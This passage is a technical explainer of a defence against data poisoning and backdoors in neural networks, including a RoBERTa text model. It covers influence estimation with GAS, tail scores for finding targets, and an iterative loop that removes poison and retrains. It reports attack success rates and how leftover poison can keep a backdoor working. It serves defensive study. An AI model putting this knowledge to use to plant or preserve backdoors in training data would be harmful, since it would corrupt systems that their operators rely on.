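The researchers pre-trained a ResNet9 on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then trained it further to distinguish the other two. They chose a test image that the network misclassified in 10–20% of repeated training runs, so that removing a small amount of data would have a visible effect. Each estimator ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction. The researchers removed a fixed percentage from the top of each ranking, trained 20 new models from the same pre-trained parameters, and counted how many misclassified the test image. A higher error rate meant that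 the estimator had found images the correct prediction depended on. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes, removing up to 30% of the training set.

The renormalised estimators did at least as well on average as the originals at every percentage of data removed. GAS-L was the best overall, although GAS did slightly better at high percentages. Renormalised influence functions matched GAS and GAS-L up to about 5%, but improved little beyond 10%, while the other two kept improving. The researchers left out representer points, which did worse than removing images at random.

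This is stronger evidence than the test with the zeros, because it measures the effect of the removed data directly. It also counters the suspicion that the cosines in GAS merely pick out training images that look like the test image, whether or not the model relied on them. However, the test images were all borderline cases, so the experiment does not establish how well the ranking works for predictions that the model makes reliably, which are harder to change by removing data.

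### Why GAS uses several checkpoints

To find out whether one checkpoint would be enough, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared GAS with versions that used only the starting parameters or only the final ones. They tested backdoors that made a network classify cars as dogs, text poisoning attacks on short film reviews, and image poisoning attacks on single CIFAR-10 pictures. The values below are the average AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples, and the ranges cover different reviews or pairs of classes:

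| Attack | Start only | All checkpoints | End only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, one pixel | 0.043 | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Backdoor, four pixels | 0.048 | 0.989 | 0.860 |
| Backdoor, noise pattern | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Text poisoning | 0.283–0.789 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.886–0.992 |
| Image poisoning | 0.773–0.912 | 0.888–0.962 | 0.604–0.837 |

Using all the checkpoints gave the best average in every case. For the backdoors, the starting parameters were random, so the network had not yet learned anything about the trigger, and its gradients did little better than chance at finding the poison. The final checkpoint did much better on the backdoors, but it was the worst choice for image poisoning, behind even the starting parameters.

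The starting checkpoint may work better against that attack because the attacker crafts the poisoned pictures on the same pre-trained network that training starts from. The pictures surround the target in the network's feature space, so poison and target may already have similar gradients before training. But text poisoning also started from a pre-trained model, and the final checkpoint worked better there. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack therefore can't know which single checkpoint to use.

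Averaging across checkpoints also helps when the poisoned examples differ from one another. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that each example may be most influential at a different time, depending on when the model learns the features it shares with the target. They compared only the first and last checkpoints, so a well-chosen checkpoint from the middle of training might do nearly as well as the full set. For the noise pattern, the last checkpoint alone was almost perfect.

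### Two other ways to scale

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) developed an earlier method, RelatIF, for a different problem: explaining predictions to users by showing the training examples behind them. Influence functions kept returning the same few mislabelled or unusual examples for very different inputs. An unusual example can affect many predictions because it shifts the whole model a long way.

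They therefore looked for the example that could change the test loss most if the parameters were allowed to move only a fixed small distance δ. Changing example i's weight in training by a small amount ε moves the parameters by about ε · ‖H⁻¹g(i)‖, where H is the Hessian, so ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹g(i)‖. The resulting change in the test loss is ε times the example's influence. The limit δ is the same for all examples, so the ranking depends on:

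RelatIF(i) = ⟨g(test), H⁻¹g(i)⟩ / ‖H⁻¹g(i)‖

This method ranks training examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter shift each example causes. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters.

Barshan and colleagues used both influence functions and RelatIF to list the five most influential training examples for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The influence function lists contained 4,869 different training images, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. The RelatIF lists contained 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. RelatIF therefore favours examples that the model fits well and that are specific to one prediction, and targeted poison typically has both properties.

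RelatIF's drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Ordinary influence functions need only one product with the inverse Hessian for each prediction. RelatIF also needs the length of H⁻¹g(i) for each training example, so 50,000 training emails require 50,000 such products. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this intractable, because a single product can take hours on a large network. They also write that Barshan and colleagues used training sets of only a few hundred examples, which contradicts the CIFAR-10 results above. However, those results used an approximate Hessian and a network of 24,234 parameters, while a ResNet9 has several million.

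In practice, RelatIF can be nearly the same as the plain cosine of the two gradients. Researchers usually add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and with heavy damping, H⁻¹g(i) points in almost the same direction as g(i). *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) makes this point and reports that plain cosines selected training images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often selected outliers.

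The other alternative is to divide each example's gradient by the size of its loss derivative, |∂ℓ/∂a|, instead of by its full length. This removes only the factor that causes the low-loss penalty. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that it did slightly better than GAS on the test with the zeros, with an AUPRC of 0.998 against 0.977, and about equally well on speech and image backdoors. GAS was better on text poisoning. They attribute this to the size of the text model, RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. In such a large model, the rest of the gradient can also vary greatly in length between examples, and dividing by the full length corrects for both sources of variation. Dividing by the full length is also easier to program, because standard software returns the gradient for each parameter and not the loss derivative.

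### The case for keeping gradient length

Renormalisation discards real information about gradient size. In the two-parameter example at the start of this section, a training step on the clean example would lower the test loss 50 times as much as a step on the poisoned one. GAS also gives the same score to an example with a substantial gradient and one whose gradient is almost zero, if both point the same way.

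Hammoudeh and Lowd reply that an estimator dominated by gradient length mostly finds examples that affect many predictions, while a defender needs the ones that affect a few targets. Removing an example that affects many predictions can still matter for any one of them. When Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained, the loss on the digit rose by an average of 0.0106 with influence functions and 0.0084 with RelatIF. The difference was within the margin of error, but removing the examples ranked first by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far.

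Researchers who trace the outputs of generative models use cosines for the same reason. *Influcoder* (2026), for example, uses them for language models to avoid giving too much weight to examples with long gradients. But cosines do not remove global effects completely. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the influence scores for four music-generating models into a part common to all outputs, a part shared by groups of outputs and a part specific to each output. They found the common part with every method they tried, including one based on cosines. Ordinary predictions can therefore share influential examples even after renormalisation.

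The strongest recent evidence for the objection comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gave a small language model a bonus reward for answering one nonsense word with another, then tried to find the responses that had earned the bonus. GAS had a precision of 0.38 to 0.42 in three training runs, compared with about 0.09 by chance. Ranking by gradient length alone, which ignores the behaviour being traced, had a precision of 0.39 to 0.42 and beat GAS in two of the three runs.

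Much of this result comes from the training method, which compares responses to the same prompt and provides no training signal when they all earn the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, so the steps where it applied tended to have longer gradients. All the responses in a step also shared one gradient, so no estimator could tell them apart. When Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each response and controlled for fluency, GAS and gradient length each did better than chance in two of the three runs, though not the same two.

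Gradient length can therefore help find poison in some settings, but it is unreliable. In the speech backdoor that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied, many clean recordings had longer gradients than any of the poisoned ones. Length alone also does not help find a target. A training example's gradient has the same length whichever prediction the defender is checking, so a ranking by length would be the same for the competitor's newsletter as for every ordinary email. The direction of the gradients, however, can reveal a group of training examples that supports one prediction and not the others.

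## Scoring test predictions for an unusual group of influential examples

Checking 1,000 emails against a training set of 50,000 produces 50 million GAS values. The defender needs to reduce each email's influence profile to a single score that is high when a group of training examples has unusual influence on the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this in FIT, their framework for identifying targets. FIT also covers estimating influence and removing poisoned examples, and a defender can replace any of its parts with a better method. Finding the targets takes six steps:

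1. Choose the analysis set.
2. Compute the GAS profile of each prediction.
3. Standardise each profile by subtracting its median from every value and dividing by a measure of its spread, called Q.
4. Take the κ-th largest standardised value in each profile. This is the prediction's tail score.
5. Rank the predictions from the highest tail score to the lowest.
6. Inspect the predictions at the top.

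The defender chooses κ (kappa), a whole number such as 10. If a prediction has a tail score of 8 with κ = 10, its tenth most influential training example lies 8 units of spread above the median. The score leaves out the bottom of the profile because poisoned examples have positive influence on the target.

Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted GAS profiles from an image poisoning attack and a speech backdoor. In the targets' profiles, the poisoned examples formed a separate hump at much higher values than the clean ones. The other predictions' profiles had no such hump and closely followed a normal distribution.

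### Choosing which predictions to check

Reported errors are good inputs to score first. A successful attack always produces a wrong answer, so targets are much more common among errors than among inputs in general. If a filter misclassifies 2% of 10,000 emails, a single target is one of 200 errors instead of one of 10,000 emails. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise give the most anomalous misclassified input as an example of a likely target. But someone has to notice the error first, and people may not notice that a newsletter went to their spam folder.

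The defender can also check inputs where an error would be costly or would profit someone, such as messages from large customers or requests for payment. This can expose an attack before anyone complains, and the organisation can hold a suspicious message while it investigates. But the defender has to guess what an attacker wants, and may guess wrong.

A random sample requires no such guess, but it is unlikely to contain a rare target. If one email in 10,000 is a target, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including it. Random sampling works better against a backdoor that the attacker uses often. If 1% of incoming messages carry the trigger, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

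The analysis set should include ordinary predictions as well as any the defender suspects, because a tail score is meaningful only in comparison with others. If the set consisted only of reported errors and most of them came from the same backdoor, their scores would all be high and none would stand out. To investigate one misfiled newsletter, the defender could add a few hundred other emails that the filter classed as spam. Hammoudeh and Lowd used sets of 126 to 451 predictions, with between 1 and 35 targets in each.

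Adding predictions has a cost, however. Each needs its own influence profile, and each innocent prediction has some chance of outranking the target.

### Measuring spread when outliers are expected

Raw GAS values from different predictions are not directly comparable. One email's gradient may point in roughly the same direction as the gradients of most training emails, which raises its whole profile, while another email's profile may be centred on zero. Standardising measures how far each value lies above the bulk of its own profile:

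standardised value(i) = (v(i) − median) / Q

Here v(i) is the GAS value of training example i.

Standardising data in the usual way, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, works badly here. The group of very high outliers the defender is looking for raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so every member looks less unusual than it is.

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown value, the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before an estimate becomes useless. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the standard deviation a breakdown value of 0%, since a single outlier can make it as large as you like. The median's breakdown value is about 50%, the highest possible.

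For the spread, Hammoudeh and Lowd use Q, which Rousseeuw and Croux introduced in 1993. It is based on the differences between pairs of values:

Q = 2.2219 × the r-th smallest value of |v(i) − v(j)| over all pairs of examples

r = h(h − 1)/2, where h is half of n, rounded down, plus 1

The number r is "h choose 2", the number of pairs that can be formed from h items. For ten training examples, h is 6 and r is 15, so Q is 2.2219 times the 15th smallest of the 45 differences. For large training sets, r is about a quarter of the total number of pairs. The factor 2.2219 makes Q approximately equal to the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed.

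This choice of r protects Q from outliers. If at least h of the n values are clean, then at least r of the pairwise differences are between clean values. The r-th smallest difference therefore can't exceed the range of the clean values, however extreme the poisoned values are. With ten examples, this holds for up to four outliers.

A better-known robust measure is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median, multiplied by a constant. It resists outliers as well as Q but is less precise. Hammoudeh and Lowd give efficiencies of 82% for Q and 37% for the MAD on normally distributed data, so the MAD needs more than twice as much data for the same precision. The MAD also treats deviations above and below the median alike, which suits symmetric data. Q doesn't assume symmetry, which helps when the outliers are all on one side.

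A training set of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion pairs, but the defender does not need to list them all. Croux and Rousseeuw found an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, and the Python library statsmodels includes it. Recent software uses a constant of about 2.2191. Fritz and Filzmoser, in the manual page for *qn*, their R version, explain that a correction to the constant changed results by about 0.12%. The choice of constant multiplies every tail score by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking.

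### A worked example

Suppose a model is trained on ten examples, three of them poisoned. The table compares a target with an ordinary test example that very closely resembles one training example.

| | Target | Non-target |
|---|---|---|
| Influence values | −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 9, 10, 11 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 11 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15th smallest difference | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 4.44 | 2.22 |
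| Tail score, κ = 1 | 2.25 | 4.73 |
| Tail score, κ = 2 | 2.03 | 0.68 |
| Tail score, κ = 3 | 1.80 | 0.68 |
| Tail score, κ = 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Tail score, κ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

With κ = 1, the tail score depends on the single most influential example. Both profiles have a highest value of 11, but the non-target's other values are closer together, so it scores (11 − 0.5) / 2.22 = 4.73, while the target scores (11 − 1) / 4.44 = 2.25. The defender would therefore inspect the non-target before the target.

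With κ = 3, the score uses the third-largest value, so a single close look-alike is no longer enough to produce a high score. The target's third-largest value is still high, at 9, which gives (9 − 1) / 4.44 = 1.80. The non-target's is only 2, which gives (2 − 0.5) / 2.22 = 0.68.

With κ = 4, the score depends on clean data because there are only three poisoned examples, and the two predictions tie. With κ = 5, the non-target ranks higher again.

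With the mean and standard deviation, the target would still score highest at κ = 3, by 1.20 to 0.23. But if the poison were stronger, with values of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 instead of 9, 10 and 11, this score would rise only from 1.20 to 1.24, while the score based on the median and Q would rise from 1.80 to 202.

If influence is standardised using the mean and standard deviation, m out of n training examples with the same very high influence can't score much above √((n − m)/m), however influential they are. For 50 poisoned emails among 50,000, the limit is about 32, which would rarely matter. But the limit falls as the poison's share grows, so this score works worst against large attacks, which should be the easiest to detect.

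### Choosing κ

The defender should set κ well below the number of poisoned examples in the smallest attack they want to catch, because an influence estimator may not rank every poisoned example among the most influential. If an attack uses 50 poisoned emails but only 30 have unusually high influence, a κ of 40 would miss the attack.

A low κ can catch smaller attacks but gives more false alarms from near-duplicates. One way to choose κ is to estimate how many examples an attacker needs. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, text poisoning attacks with fewer than 10 examples did not succeed consistently, and the image backdoors needed at least 100 to reach a 50% success rate. A κ of 10 would be low enough for most attacks of these kinds, but too high for the attack by Shafahi and colleagues that needed only one poisoned image.

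Hammoudeh and Lowd used κ = 10 for the speech backdoor, the image backdoors and the text poisoning, and κ = 2 for the image poisoning. They also tested how much the choice mattered:

| Attack | Poisoned examples | κ values tested | Variation in AUPRC, GAS | Variation in AUPRC, GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text poisoning | 50 | 1 to 25 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Image backdoors | 150 | 2 to 50 | 5.8% | 1.8% |

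The results hardly changed with κ, so the defender does not need an exact value. Even κ = 1 worked for text, which suggests that few ordinary reviews had a single influence as strong as the poison. But the highest κ in each test was only a half or a third of the number of poisoned examples, so the tests do not cover the harder case in which κ is close to that number.

The choice mattered more for image poisoning, where GAS and GAS-L find the poisoned examples less reliably. Hammoudeh and Lowd varied the number of poisoned images and measured the average AUPRC for finding the target with both values of κ:

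| Poisoned images | GAS, κ = 2 | GAS, κ = 10 | GAS-L, κ = 2 | GAS-L, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.402 | 0.193 |
| 150 | 0.840 | 0.866 | 0.499 | 0.352 |
| 200 | 0.721 | 0.884 | 0.463 | 0.427 |
| 250 | 0.737 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.389 |
| 400 | 0.717 | 0.808 | 0.418 | 0.436 |

With GAS, κ = 10 was about as good as κ = 2 for the smallest attack and better for the larger ones. With GAS-L, κ = 10 halved the score for the smallest attack and was worse for all but the largest. Results varied widely between trials, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so small differences in the table mean little.

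A defender doesn't know the type of attack, so they can't choose κ to suit it. Based on these results, a κ of 10 looks like a reasonable default for GAS. Trying several values takes little extra computation, because the defender can reuse the same influence profiles and read a different position in each sorted list. However, each extra ranking gives non-target predictions another chance to reach the top.

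The paper's text defines the tail score as the κ-th largest value, but its formula, read strictly, gives the (κ+1)-th largest. This makes little difference at κ = 10, but at κ = 2 anyone reproducing the method from the formula would use the third-largest value instead of the second.

### Comparing predictions within a class

Different classes can have very different influence profiles. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that target identification generally improves if the defender calculates the median and Q only from training examples with the predicted label, and ranks each prediction only against others with that label.

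Restricting the training examples to those labelled with the predicted class removes an ordinary difference between classes. A training step on a picture of a dog raises the model's score for "dog" and lowers its scores for other classes, so when the model predicts "dog" for a test image, the training pictures of dogs tend to have more positive influence than the rest. If the defender standardised against all ten classes in CIFAR-10, part of the tail score would reflect this difference. The poison normally remains in the restricted profile because attackers usually give poisoned examples the label they want for the target.

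Ranking within a class corrects for differences in how varied the classes are. Suppose many frog pictures in a training set are near-duplicates, and ordinary "frog" predictions have tail scores of about 6, while ordinary "truck" predictions have scores of about 3. A targeted image that the model classifies as a truck, with a tail score of 5, would rank below most of the frogs in a combined list but first among the trucks.

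Looking at one class also makes robust statistics more important, because the poison is a larger share of a smaller group. The speech dataset has 3,000 clean recordings of ten spoken digits, and each attack adds 21 to 28 poisoned recordings to the training data. That is less than 1% of the whole training set but, if the digits are equally common, about 8% of the recordings with the attacker's label. At that share, a score computed from the mean and standard deviation couldn't exceed about 3.5 for the poisoned group, however strong its influence, while Q would still be far from its breakdown point.

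Ranking each class separately gives the defender fewer predictions to compare. With 200 predictions spread evenly over ten classes, each ranking has only 20 entries, which makes it harder to tell what a normal score looks like.

### Why there is no universal threshold

Hammoudeh and Lowd use tail scores only to rank predictions. They don't set a fixed score above which a prediction counts as a target, because the scores of ordinary predictions vary with the model, the dataset and the training settings.

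The threshold has to depend on the size of the training set. If a profile follows a normal distribution, its tenth-largest value will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the median for 1,000 training examples, and about 3.5 for 50,000. A common rule of thumb treats anything more than three standard deviations from the centre as an outlier. With 50,000 examples and κ = 10, this rule would flag practically every prediction, even if none of the profiles contained an unusual group. The threshold also has to depend on κ, since the second-largest of 50,000 values is typically about 4.0 standard deviations above the median.

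A defender could set a threshold for a particular model using the scores of predictions that are probably not targets. Frazier (2026) criticises the ad hoc rules common in anomaly detection and proposes scoring each observation by the probability of a result at least as extreme. For tail scores, the defender would calculate the share of ordinary predictions that score at least as high as the suspicious one.

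The number of ordinary predictions available for comparison limits how precisely the defender can judge a new score. Suppose the defender has 200 ordinary predictions and flags any new prediction that scores higher than all of them. An innocent prediction from the same population has a 1 in 201 chance of being flagged, so a defender who checks 1,000 innocent predictions will flag about five by chance. The comparison set also has to be mostly free of targets, because a few targets with very high scores would raise the threshold and hide others.

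### Deciding where to stop

The simplest approach is to take as many of the top-ranked predictions as an analyst has time to inspect. This works well when the targets rank near the top, as they usually did in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments.

The analyst can also look for a gap in the scores. If the highest scores are 14.2, 13.8, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.8, the first two predictions are worth investigating and the others look ordinary. If they are 5.3, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the ranking gives little reason to suspect any of them. A gap is only a clue, because a weak attack may not produce one and an unusual prediction unrelated to any attack can.

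For each prediction near the top, the analyst should check whether the model's answer is wrong. A high tail score means that a small group of training examples strongly supports the answer, which can happen even when the answer is right. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this with a backdoor that made a network classify cars as dogs. When they put the trigger on pictures of real dogs, the poisoned examples also strongly influenced the correct answer, "dog". These pictures usually had lower tail scores than the targeted cars, but some scored much higher. Depending on the trigger, a dog could be mistaken for a target 5–20% of the time.

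The analyst should then examine the training examples in the cluster. Fifty emails that arrived in the same week from new accounts and contain the same odd phrase would support the suspicion of an attack, while fifty monthly invoices from a long-standing supplier would suggest an innocent explanation. Examining the cluster is harder when it consists of images whose changes are too small to see. In a clean-label attack, the labels also look correct, so an ordinary-looking cluster does not rule out poisoning.

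### What the ranking means when there was no attack

Some prediction will rank first even if nobody has tampered with the training data. In that case, it is the one that depends most heavily on a small group of clean examples. It may belong to a rare type of email, or the training set may contain many near-duplicates. A κ of 10 filters out predictions that depend on one or two unusual examples, but not those that depend on twenty versions of the same form letter.

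FIT in its basic form does not test whether an attack took place. It takes the most anomalous prediction as the target and removes the training examples behind it. If the defender applied it automatically to a clean model, it would delete useful data. If the suspected prediction was correct, removal would continue until the model got it wrong. An analyst therefore needs to confirm that the prediction is wrong before removing anything.

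Hammoudeh and Lowd tested only models that an attacker had successfully poisoned. Their AUPRC figures measure how well the targets rank above the same model's other predictions. AUPRC is undefined when there are no targets, so the figures don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean models. A defender could estimate that rate by training a similar model on data from a trusted source, if any is available, and recording its highest tail scores.

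## Finding and removing the poisoned training examples

Once an analyst has confirmed that a top-ranked prediction is wrong, the defender has to decide how many of the training examples in its cluster to delete. Hammoudeh and Lowd decide this by deleting examples and retraining the model in rounds.

### The removal loop

The loop requires a confirmed target and a cutoff in the same units as the tail score. A cutoff of 3 means 3 units of spread above the median of the target's influence profile.

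1. Compute the target's GAS profile and standardise it.
2. Delete every training example whose standardised influence is at or above the cutoff.
3. Retrain the model on the remaining examples, from the original starting parameters.
4. Check the target. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, go back to step 1 with the new model, lowering the cutoff from time to time.

Suppose the spam filter's training set contains 50 poisoned emails. With a cutoff of 4, the defender deletes 22 of them in the first round, but the retrained filter still classifies the newsletter as spam. The defender recomputes the profile, lowers the cutoff to 3.5, and deletes another 17 poisoned emails and one clean one. After retraining, the filter delivers the newsletter, so the defender stops with 11 poisoned emails still in the training set.

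The defender recomputes influence in every round because the estimates vary between training runs, and because a model trained without the strongest poison may rely on different examples. An example that was below the cutoff in one round can therefore be above it in the next, even if the cutoff stays the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd used these settings:

| Attack | Starting cutoff | Reduction | When |
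|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 3 | 0.25 | Every four rounds |
| Image backdoors | 2 | 0.25 | Every four rounds |
| Text poisoning | 4 | 0.5 | Every round |
| Image poisoning | 3 | 0.25 | Every round |

A high starting cutoff and small reductions protect clean data but can require more rounds of retraining. If the clean influence values followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of 2 would delete about 2.3% of the clean examples in the first round, compared with 0.13% at a cutoff of 3 and 0.003% at 4. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack can start with a high cutoff and accept the extra rounds.

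Because the defender uses the target's prediction to decide when to stop, they don't have to guess how much poison there is. A wrong guess can lead them to delete too much or too little. If 50 of 25,000 pictures are poisoned, deleting the most suspicious 1% discards at least 200 clean pictures, while deleting the most suspicious 0.1% leaves at least 25 poisoned ones. The loop also keeps unusual clean examples that matter only to other predictions, such as the training set's only invoice from a rare supplier.

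The loop stops when the model no longer gives the attacker's answer, but with more than two classes the new answer could also be wrong. A defender who knows the correct label should check that the new answer matches it. If the defender has found several targets of the same attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest averaging their influence profiles and running the loop until the model classifies all of them correctly. They also suggest limiting how much the loop can delete before a person reviews the case, because an attacker could try to provoke needless deletion.

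### How well GAS ranks the poisoned examples

The loop removes little clean data only if the poisoned examples rank above the clean ones. To test the ranking separately from finding the target, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked a real target of each attack at random and ranked all training examples by their influence on it. The table gives the average AUPRC for poison identification. The ranges cover different pairs of spoken digits, image classes and triggers, or film reviews.

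| | Speech backdoor | Image backdoors | Text poisoning | Image poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison's share of training set | Under 1% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| GAS | 0.876–1.000 | 0.738–0.999 | 0.985–1 | 0.848–0.962 |
| GAS-L | 0.911–1.000 | 0.805–1.000 | 0.996–1 | 0.769–0.942 |
| TracInCP | 0.301–0.898 | 0.264–0.809 | 0.009–0.628 | 0.464–0.602 |
| TracIn | 0.255–0.630 | 0.130–0.435 | 0.006–0.245 | 0.171–0.265 |
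| Influence functions | 0.350–0.847 | 0.042–0.170 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.066–0.150 |
| Representer points | 0.052–0.143 | 0.021–0.033 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.017–0.028 |

The gap is widest for text, where GAS-L ranked every poisoned example above every clean one in all but one trial. TracInCP's results depended heavily on the target review. It scored 0.628 for "do not see this film" but only 0.009 for "oh come on", although both are short and negative and each attack used 50 poisoned examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the original estimators' poor results on text to the size of the language model.

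Influence functions did unexpectedly well on speech, where they beat TracInCP for six of the ten digit pairs, but they did far worse than TracInCP on text and images. A defender who tested them only on speech would not have found this weakness.

GAS did worst on a one-pixel trigger that made a network classify aeroplanes as birds, scoring 0.738. GAS-L did better than GAS on all six image backdoors but worse on all four image poisoning attacks. Renormalisation also improved the static estimators on every attack, usually by a factor of about ten.

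### How much poison and clean data the loop removes

Hammoudeh and Lowd then ran the full loop, using one randomly chosen target each time:

| Attack | Poison removed, GAS | Poison removed, GAS-L | Clean data removed, GAS | Clean data removed, GAS-L | Change in test accuracy, GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 98.1% | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoors | 87.6% | 92.3% | 0.50% | 0.73% | −0.1 |
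| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.03% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 58.6% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.0 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points. The stopping rule guarantees a 0% attack success rate on the analysed target, and the loop removed little clean data. Even for the image backdoors, GAS removed only about 50 of 9,850 clean images on average.

The worst result came from a noise pattern that made a network classify aeroplanes as birds. GAS removed 1.39% of the clean data and accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while GAS-L removed 1.55% and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. All the image backdoor experiments started with a cutoff of 2, the lowest of the four, which probably explains part of the higher loss.

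### Comparison with Deep k-NN

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence that removes poisoned images without knowing the target. It is designed for attacks that surround the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space. For example, if the target is an aeroplane and the poisoned images are frogs, the poisoned frogs have features like those of aeroplanes. Deep k-NN finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and deletes the image if its label is not the most common among them. k should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that clean images always outnumber poisoned ones among the neighbours.

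Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images in 102 attacks of a type that Hammoudeh and Lowd also studied, along with 4.3% of the clean images. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that their own loop removed about a hundredth of that share, but the two experiments differed greatly in scale. Peri and colleagues filtered sets of only 500 images, with five poisoned images in each, so 4.3% is about 21 clean images. Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop removed 0.02% of a much larger training set, or about five clean images. Unlike Deep k-NN, GAS also left a third of the poison in place. Against the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones.

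Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that Peri and colleagues had an easier task because they pre-trained their network on 48,000 clean images of the same ten classes. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's setting, the network was not pre-trained on the attacked classes. They adapted Deep k-NN to produce a ranking, tried three values of k and kept the best result. Deep k-NN's AUPRC for finding the poison was between 0.027 and 0.208, compared with 0.848 to 0.962 for GAS. This fairer comparison suggests that Deep k-NN depends on having good features before training on the poisoned data. It can still be useful when a defender has such features but doesn't know the target.

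### Why an attack can stop while poison remains

The model gives the attacker's answer only if the poisoned examples influence the prediction more than the clean examples supporting the correct answer. If the difference is small, removing a few of the most influential poisoned examples can make the attack fail. The loop removes those examples first and stops once the attack fails, without searching for the rest.

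Image poisoning was the least reliable of the four attacks, succeeding 77.9% of the time even with all 50 poisoned images in place. It succeeded least often, at 60%, when it tried to make the network classify frogs as deer, and here GAS had to remove only 36% of the poison on average. In another test, the researchers used 250 poisoned images to make the network classify dogs as birds. GAS removed 28.8% of them before the prediction changed, leaving about 178, more than three times the number in the standard attack.

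A control experiment by Peri and colleagues supports this. They deleted a random 10% of the training images, which removed 47 of the 510 poisoned images, or fewer than one per attack. All of the attacks had succeeded before the deletion, but afterward they failed 33.2% of the time. A corrected prediction is therefore weak evidence that the poison is gone. A defender could retrain several times with different random seeds and accept the result only if the target is classified correctly every time, though this takes more computing.

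How the defender searches for a cutoff also affects how much poison remains. For backdoors that made a network classify cars as dogs, Hammoudeh and Lowd tried a faster version of the loop that computes influence once, then keeps roughly doubling the amount of deleted data until the prediction changes. With GAS, the faster loop stopped after removing 47% to 68% of the poison, depending on the trigger, and almost no clean data. The standard loop removed at least 92% of the poison in the same attacks, but also 0.26% to 0.67% of the clean data.

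Any poison left in the data may make the same target fail again when the organisation next retrains, either by chance or because the attacker has added more poisoned examples. With a backdoor, the remaining poison may also still work on other inputs that carry the trigger.

### Effect on targets the defender did not analyse

The two backdoors had many targets, so Hammoudeh and Lowd could check whether removing poison found through one target also protected the others. For speech, the attack success rate over all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. For images, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. GAS-L had removed more of the image poison than GAS.

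Knowing one target was therefore enough to disable most of each attack. But with GAS, the image trigger still worked about 12% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, such as a spammer who can send more messages.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, show that a backdoor may need few poisoned images. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. Then they deleted a random share of the poisoned images and retrained. Deleting less than 80% did not improve results on patched test images, and even at 80% the remaining 100 images kept the backdoor working. Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop did better partly because it removed a larger share, leaving about 19 of 150 poisoned images on average with GAS.

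To protect other targets, the defender can keep lowering the cutoff after the first target recovers. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not do this in their main experiments, so their figures for other targets may understate what the method can do. Lowering the cutoff further deletes more clean data, and the defender no longer has a clear signal for when to stop. If the deleted examples reveal the trigger, the defender can get a new signal by adding the trigger to ordinary inputs and checking how many the model gets wrong.

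Removing more examples is worthwhile only if the weaker poison still ranks above the clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by scoring the estimators on only the least influential tenth of the poisoned examples. For the image backdoors, they also halved the strength of the triggers and used 1,000 poisoned images, 10% of the training set. GAS and GAS-L remained very good at finding the weakest poison in speech, images and text, while the original estimators generally fell to an AUPRC near zero. But the models had trained on all the poison, so the test does not show how well GAS would rank the weakest examples after a defender deleted the rest and retrained.

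### Smaller and larger attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd also varied the number of poisoned examples, keeping to attacks that succeeded at least half the time. The table gives the range of average AUPRC for poison identification:

| Attack | Poisoned examples | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 10–30 | 0.968–0.990 | 0.922–0.974 | 0.643–0.772 |
| Image backdoors | 100–500 | 0.848–0.984 | 0.866–0.992 | 0.479–0.540 |
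| Text poisoning | 10–50 | 0.996–1 | 0.999–1 | 0.298–0.575 |
| Image poisoning | 40–400 | 0.726–0.906 | 0.692–0.866 | 0.238–0.495 |

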